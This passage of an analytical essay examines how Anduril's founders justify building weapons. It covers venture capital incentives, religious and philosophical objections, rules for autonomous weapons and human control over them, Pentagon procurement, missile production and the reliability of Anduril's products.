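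Anduril needs a justification more than other companies do, because whether a weapon improves the future depends on who uses it and against whom. For example, the essay lists nuclear fission among history's good quests, but fission led directly to the atomic bomb, which Stephens says humanity recoiled from.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, takes nearly the opposite view of ethics. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she described it as a practice that people never finish and have to cultivate in their relations with others. She also worried about the political consequences of thinking of oneself purely as an individual. Stephens and Wagner write about history as a record of exceptional individuals. They don't mention the people the weapon will be used on, or the taxpayers who will buy it, in their account of how to choose a quest.

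Stephens's own career also partly fits the essay's criticism. The essay calls it a bad quest for a successful founder to become a venture capitalist and compete for shares in popular deals. Stephens is a venture capitalist, though he became one before he had founded a company. The essay also warns founders against spending their time on podcasts. Stephens told one podcast, Uncapped, that venture capital had taught him "six inches of depth" about everything, which became boring, and that Anduril was the antidote.

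In the same conversation, in December 2025, Stephens offered a simpler scheme that places Anduril more openly. He sorts activities by how they feel and by whether they are good:

| | Is good | Is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels good** | Education and health technology | Gambling, pornography |
| **Feels bad** | Disciplining children, law and order, national defense, Anduril | Murder, theft, cheating |

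Anduril's square in the table fits Augustine's remark in *The City of God* that a wise man will lament having to fight even just wars. The table is useful against people who think that disgust at weapons settles the matter, but it doesn't show that a weapon is good, since any arms dealer could claim the same square. Showing that depends on the earlier arguments about protecting people and sparing civilians.

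Building Anduril may no longer feel bad. Stephens told Sourcery that defense technology was "incredibly unpopular" in 2017 and that now almost nothing is as popular. Investing in Anduril presumably feels good. Stephens thinks the things society needs rules for are those that feel good and make money, because people will keep selling them whatever harm they do.

### Investors who need fast growth

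Schwarz's main objection, in the policy brief *Beware the Hype*, is that venture capital funds need military startups to grow fast to earn high returns, and that moving fast and breaking things is dangerous where technology helps decide who lives and dies. A food-delivery company can release a faulty app and fix it the next week, but a similar fault in a targeting system may kill somebody before anyone fixes it.

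Stephens's description of his own business gives the objection some support. He told Uncapped that Founders Fund would like 40 or 50 percent of each venture fund to end up in its five or six best companies, so much depends on whether those few keep growing. He also warned founders about what he calls kamikaze rounds, in which an investor puts in a huge sum at a valuation far above what the business can support. He thinks this often destroys companies. Anduril's valuation makes sense only if the company sells many more weapons.

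Still, an incentive to hurry does not prove that Anduril has skipped a test, and speed sometimes has a military purpose. Stephens told Arena that the United States fired about 1,000 Tomahawk missiles in the first weeks of the Iran war, when it was making a few hundred a year. The older defense contractors also answer to shareholders. Schwarz's point is strongest when growth conflicts with caution, for example when a company must choose between another year of trials and a contract it needs before its next funding round.

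Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and whose venture firm backed Anduril in 2017, accepts much of this. In *Our Duties as Defense Technologists*, he writes that anyone with a large financial interest in defense, himself included, feels at least a slight pull toward confrontation. He quotes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the "military-industrial complex". He argues that investors and founders may promote the best technology for deterring or defeating enemies but must not push the country toward war, since that decision belongs to the people and their representatives. He plans to build defense companies to a successful size and then sell his stakes.

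The rule is good, and unusually candid for an investor, but it is hard to follow because selling a weapon usually means persuading somebody that they will need it. In the same essay, Lonsdale writes that America was on a "collision course" with Xi Jinping's China and that his startups exist to "terrify and deter" enemies. He is arguing for deterrence, but a senator might hear an argument for confrontation. An investor who sells out early still has an incentive to promote demand, because the price depends on how many weapons the buyers expect the government to want. Nobody enforces the rule. Lonsdale asks who should sit on these companies' boards and what their incentives should be, but he doesn't answer.

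Stephens mostly keeps to Lonsdale's rule in public. When Arena asked him about the lessons of the Iran war, he talked about stockpiles, costs and factories. The interviewer did not ask whether the war was just, and Stephens did not offer a view. He has said that he welcomes public debate about American strikes on Venezuelan boats because debate leads to better policy. This restraint may be proper for a supplier, but it leaves others to answer the first question in just war theory, which is whether going to war is just.

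Augustine offers a partial justification for that. He held that a good man may fight for an ungodly king, so long as the order does not plainly break God's law, because the guilt then falls on the king. But a Roman soldier could not easily resign, while an engineer can, and an investor can put the money somewhere else.

### Christian objections

Christians disagreed about war long before Augustine. Tertullian wrote around the year 200 that when Christ disarmed Peter, he disarmed every soldier. Stephens acknowledges that theologians still argue about war, and he thinks the arguments have made the tradition stronger.

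Pope Francis challenged the just war tradition itself in the encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* (2020). He wrote that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with newer technologies, had made it very difficult to speak of a just war, because their harm to innocent people would probably always outweigh any good. In a footnote, he added that Augustine forged a concept of just war "that we no longer uphold in our own day". Stephens has a substantive answer to this. If modern weapons are the trouble because they kill civilians indiscriminately, then countries need weapons that don't. The Catholic catechism also still allows countries to defend themselves by force under strict conditions.

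Leo XIV, an Augustinian who succeeded Francis in 2025, has raised a different objection. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026, he condemned the growing practice of delegating decisions about life and death to machines. By that reasoning, using a weapon so precise that it never hit a civilian would still be wrong if no person had decided to kill. In the same message Leo criticized the private financial interests behind the arms buildup, and he returned to the dangers of AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

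Some philosophers would count the absence of that person as a benefit. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) summarizes an argument that such weapons could spare soldiers the psychological and moral damage of killing. Stephens comes close to this argument when he includes among "dirty" jobs those that force people into decisions nobody should want them to make. But he told Intelligencer that he wants a human in the loop for every potentially lethal decision, so that someone is responsible for mistakes. That requirement limits the benefit, because an operator who really decides whom to kill still has to carry the burden of it. If the operator merely approves whatever the software suggests, Leo has little reason to withdraw his objection.

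## How do they want autonomous weapons to be built, bought and controlled?

Stephens wants a person behind every decision that might kill somebody. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, has said more about what the government should require. Two statements he gave Congress in 2023 are the fullest record of his views. In September he told a House subcommittee how the Pentagon should buy weapons, and on December 6 he told a Senate forum on AI and national security how the government should control them.

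### Three requests to the Senate

Schimpf asked the senators to get AI systems into military service at scale, to regulate how the military uses AI rather than how AI is developed, and to involve users and industry when officials write the rules. According to the Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements from the Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum on Artificial Intelligence*, the chief executives of Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton also attended the forum, as did lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice.

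Schimpf's case for regulating only use starts from the fact that some weapons already strike on their own under set conditions. American warships have carried one, the Phalanx gun, since 1980. It can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a sailor approving the shot. Schimpf argues that testing makes such weapons predictable and that the chain of command keeps people accountable for them. If the same is true of newer AI weapons, the government needs rules about when and where to switch them on, but has no reason to stop engineers from building them.

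Testing has its limits, though. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot had been in service for years, but its software misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to override it. Predictability isn't enough either. A landmine is the simplest weapon that strikes under set conditions, and its behavior is predictable, but most countries have banned antipersonnel mines because they explode under farmers as well as soldiers.

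### Poison gas and the case for banning development

Countries once tried Schimpf's approach with poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. Many did, and several reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Iraq had joined the protocol but still used gas against Iran in the 1980s. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned developing and producing these weapons, partly because a government that has them can break its promise not to use them at any time.

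So "regulate use, not development" is not a general principle of arms control. The two conventions also allow civilian science to continue, because they define the forbidden work by its purpose. A factory may make chlorine to purify water but not to fill shells. A similar rule could let engineers work on navigation and image recognition but forbid them to build, say, a drone meant to hunt people without an operator's approval.

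Schimpf's position is stronger on enforcement. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which provides for no routine inspections, and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons program. Chemical inspectors do better because they can look for particular substances and equipment, but autonomy is mostly software. An update could remove the requirement that a person approve a drone's attacks, and an inspector examining the aircraft would see no difference. But rules on use are also hard to enforce, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a person approved a strike.

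The Pentagon did not follow Schimpf's distinction. It regulated development, though its rules were far from a ban. The version of Directive 3000.09 in force when he spoke required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development began, and again before troops received them.

### Who answers for a strike?

Schimpf discussed accountability again in January 2025 in an interview with Andreessen Horowitz, one of Anduril's investors. In George and Schimpf (2025), *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril*, he says that the commander who uses a weapon should answer for what it does. He calls letting AI alone decide who lives and dies "a crazy version that nobody wants to have".

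He describes how this might work with Lattice, the software all of Anduril's products run on. An officer tells a team of drones to search an area for ships. The drones plan their own routes, look for targets and rearrange themselves if the enemy shoots some down. Lattice combines what they find with data from other companies' sensors, and when a threat appears, it prompts a person to decide whether to attack. The officer no longer has to steer each aircraft and can spend the time judging what the ships are doing.

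That arrangement satisfies Stephens, but Schimpf doesn't promise to keep it. He says in the same interview that the extent of automation will become a matter of "policy and degree and scope" to work out with the military, and that he doesn't want to design anything that rules out more advanced forms. His best example is defense against drones. When several drones are minutes away, three people often have to coordinate a radar, a camera and a weapon. He wants software to identify the threats, suggest a response and then carry it out automatically. The case for speed is very good here, because the targets are machines and delay can kill the people they are attacking, but it is weaker for a strike on a truck with a driver.

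Schimpf's principle requires someone to be accountable for a strike, but not to decide on it, so it permits weapons that Stephens's would forbid. A commander could answer for an attack that no person chose, just as a ship's captain answers for a grounding that happens while he is asleep. Accountability also applies only after a strike, and only if somebody was at fault. Military law generally holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about. If a weapon does something that testing didn't reveal, a court may find nobody at fault. Schimpf's answer has to be better testing, but he says himself that the enemy is "constantly trying to fool you", and tests can't cover tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet.

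He also considers it a benefit that autonomy reduces the "political cost of engaging", because an enemy will then believe America is willing to fight. But this reduction also makes an avoidable war easier to start.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular arms. The 1995 protocol on lasers designed to blind people supports Schimpf's approach because it bans their use and transfer but does not address their development.

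On November 21, 2026, the convention's members agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, but not to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the final text commits governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, for a text that leaves open whether any rules will be binding. The Science Diplomat reported that Washington had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

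Any rules will need consensus, so a single country can block them. Meanwhile, Anduril and its rivals will keep selling weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, a ban on those that target people, and limits on the rest. The first ban ought to be acceptable to Schimpf, because it wouldn't apply to Anduril's weapons if testing makes them as predictable as he expects.

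### Build first, then sell

In his September statement, *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence*, Schimpf (2023) argued that the United States relied too much on small numbers of "exquisite" weapons, Pentagon slang for superb, complicated and very expensive ones. He proposed also buying smaller, cheaper autonomous systems that factories could produce in quantity within 18 to 24 months.

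Schimpf wants the military to choose weapons through repeated contests between working products. He calls these contests "bake-offs" and insists that each one end in a meaningful contract. Suppose the Navy wants an underwater drone that finds mines. Traditionally it would write a long specification, grade companies' written proposals and pay the winner to develop the drone, often on a cost-plus contract. Under Schimpf's approach, three companies would develop drones with their own money and test them in a bay full of dummy mines. The Navy would count the mines each one found and promptly order several hundred drones from the winner. It would hold the contest again a year or two later to keep pressure on the winner. By 2023, he said, Congress had largely solved the problem of getting new companies through the "front door" with money for research and prototypes, but they still struggled to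 win production orders.

Anduril's 2022 manifesto, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, blames problems in defense procurement on the budgeting system that Robert McNamara introduced as defense secretary in the 1960s, which was built around efficiency and predictability. Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022) finds it odd that the company doesn't ask for the obvious remedy, flexible pools of money that officials could move between projects when a better product appeared. Without them, a company could win a Navy contest and then wait two years for a budget.

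In *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, a short version of the manifesto, Stephens (2022) complains that defense companies spend only 1 to 4 percent of revenue on their own research, while major technology companies spend 10 to 20 percent. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the Pentagon pays for much of the prime contractors' development work under contract. He is more persuasive about competition. He writes that nearly two thirds of contracts for major weapons systems have a single bidder, and that once a program is late, the government must either waste what it has spent or spend more.

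When a company develops a weapon with its "own money", taxpayers can still end up paying for the development through the price. If a company spends $50 million developing a missile that costs $180,000 to build, and sells 1,000 at $250,000 each, it recovers the $50 million and makes another $20 million. If nobody buys the missile, investors rather than the government lose the $50 million. This benefits the government, but it also gives investors a strong reason to lobby for orders. Schimpf accepts that the method has limits, and told the subcommittee that there will never be a true market for aircraft carriers.

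Anduril has also taken public money to expand. *Anduril expands rocket motor production* (ASDNews, 2026) describes $43.7 million in federal funding for the company's rocket-motor factory in Mississippi, on top of an award in December 2024. The money was awarded under the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The country had only two other suppliers of these motors, so the subsidy may be sensible.

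The Pentagon tried something close to Schimpf's plan while he was asking for it. Its Replicator program, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and bought some from Anduril. By the deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Schimpf could reply that the Pentagon never spent enough. He told Andreessen Horowitz that only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the defense budget went to products like Anduril's and that he would like 2 percent. On a budget of $850 billion, that would raise annual spending from at most $1.7 billion to $17 billion.

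### Nine years of Tomahawks

Schimpf's best example is the 2026 war with Iran. In June, he said the United States had fired about 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in four weeks, after replacing them at about 90 a year (Lazarus, 2026, *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the ‘new normal’*). At that rate, replacing those missiles would take more than nine years.

The figures Stephens gave Arena imply a shorter wait, a little over three years if production was 300 a year. That is still much too long if another war starts first. The two founders' numbers differ enough that both are probably only rough guides. The production rate also depends on what the Pentagon orders, and the old contractors can evidently plan for large numbers when they have a commitment to buy. In February 2026 the Tomahawk's maker, RTX, agreed to work up to more than 1,000 a year, a rate that would replace Schimpf's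 850 in about ten months.

Anduril's alternative is the Barracuda, a family of cruise missiles. Schimpf says the company molds the fuselage with a process used to make acrylic bathtubs, and the fuel tank with one used for plastic toys. Many suppliers can do this work. By contrast, he has heard of traditional weapons with parts that take four years to arrive. In *No Solvency, No Security*, a winter 2025 essay in American Affairs, Stephens writes that a Barracuda takes half the time to build and uses half the parts of competing missiles.

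A Barracuda can replace a Tomahawk against only some targets. The largest version carries a warhead of about 100 pounds, a tenth of the Tomahawk's. Taiwan plans to build that version for about $216,000 each, while a Tomahawk costs more than $2 million. At that price, ten Barracudas would carry about as much explosive as one Tomahawk for about the same money. They are the better buy against ten radar trucks, or against defenses that can stop only a few missiles at once, but they would do little damage to a deep bunker. This is why Schimpf asks for cheap weapons alongside expensive, advanced ones.

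### The factory as a weapon

In his essay, Stephens extends the argument from missiles to factories, writing that "production is deterrence". He argues that China's leaders may gamble on a short war over Taiwan if they expect America to run out of munitions in the first weeks, but may never start one if they see that American factories can keep replacing the missiles, because the war would then look long and costly.

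TWZ's *“Hyperscale” Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril* reports that in August 2024 Anduril announced plans for an "Arsenal" factory, which it would pay for with money from its latest funding round. Arsenal-1, near Columbus, Ohio, is a $1 billion project with five million square feet of space. Stephens writes that the company considered more than 300 sites, and he credits the choice of Ohio to its workers, its universities and an "extraordinarily competitive" package of state and local incentives.

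He expects costs to fall according to Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936. Under this law, each time a factory doubles the total number of aircraft it has built, the labor needed to build the next one falls by a constant percentage. If labor falls 20 percent with each doubling, the 1,600th aircraft takes about 41 percent as much labor as the 100th, because the total has doubled four times (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

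This is hard to reconcile with Schimpf's frequent contests. If two companies split those 1,600 aircraft evenly, each completes one fewer doubling of output, and its last aircraft takes 25 percent more labor than the single maker's would. Competition may still be worth it, since a monopolist has little reason to pass its savings on. But the Pentagon can't get the full benefit of both competition and large production runs, and neither founder says how to choose between them. The manifesto's proposal that suppliers keep more rights over their software in small programs raises a related problem, because a customer that cannot modify its software finds it harder to switch suppliers. Anduril's answer is to require open technical standards so that rival products can connect.

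In April 2025, Stephens had made a broader case for automated factories in *Tariffs Aren't Enough*, arguing that tariffs can only buy time and that American manufacturers need robots to compete. His best evidence is Hadrian, a maker of precision parts that he says works ten times faster than the industry average at half the cost. Founders Fund owns part of Hadrian, as he discloses at the end of the article. His other main example is Adidas, which built highly automated shoe factories in Germany and Atlanta, closed both after three years and, in his telling, moved the technology to China, where labor was cheaper. This weakens his case, because automation evidently did not keep production in America. For weapons, the better argument is that the Pentagon can insist on American production and pay extra for it.

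### How well do the products work?

Anduril can build quickly. Schimpf says it had a prototype border tower in about three months. Its uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-44A, first flew in October 2025, eighteen months after the Air Force picked Anduril to build one. General Atomics, a much older drone maker chosen at the same time, flew its competing aircraft two months earlier.

The record on reliability is mixed. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an Army memo about a prototype battlefield network that Anduril was building with Palantir and others. An Army technology official had rated the network's security risk "very high" because the Army couldn't control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Anduril replied that the assessment was outdated, and the Army said it had been fixing the problems. If so, the review worked as it should. But the Army's inability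 to see what users were doing bears directly on Schimpf's theory of control, since a chain of command can't hold people accountable for actions it has no record of.

More reports followed in November. Reuters wrote that two Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests in Florida. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had failed in a Navy exercise, and that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the Altius in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Anduril defends such incidents as trial and error, according to *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), and Schimpf accuses the older contractors of "fighting dirty".

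Rivals may well have encouraged the stories, but that doesn't make them false. A company that never crashed anything on a test range would probably be testing too little. But trial and error is a poor defense of what happened in Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones. The Altius is also the weapon Stephens offered as a humane alternative to artillery, and it can spare the villagers only if it goes where its operator sends it.

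The border towers have a longer record, but it is harder to interpret. In September 2026 MIT Technology Review published an investigation of deaths near surveillance towers. Several companies have built towers along the southern border. Anduril makes the ones the government calls Autonomous Surveillance Towers, Elbit America built the Integrated Fixed Towers in Arizona, and General Dynamics supplied many of the older remote video towers. A death near an Elbit tower is not evidence about Anduril's product. When someone dies near an Anduril tower, the camera may have missed the person, or it may have raised an alert that no agent answered in time. Only the first would be a failure of the technology.

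### A "bit of a bubble"

The buying plan depends on investors continuing to fund weapons before anyone has ordered them. Lazarus reports that some defense startups were raising money in 2026 at 50 or even 100 times expected revenue, and that Schimpf saw "a bit of a bubble". Stephens has also warned this year of a collapse among overvalued defense startups. Anduril is itself valued at many times its revenue, so the warnings apply to it to some degree. A collapse would hurt the Pentagon as well as investors, because a missile is hard to maintain or reorder when its maker has gone bankrupt.

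Schimpf also told the Fortune audience in 2026 that in any fashionable industry about 90 percent of the returns go to the top two companies. In 2023 he had told Congress that bringing in many new companies would drive prices down. If his 2026 claim is right, the Pentagon may pay lower prices for a few years and then be buying from two large suppliers again, including Anduril.
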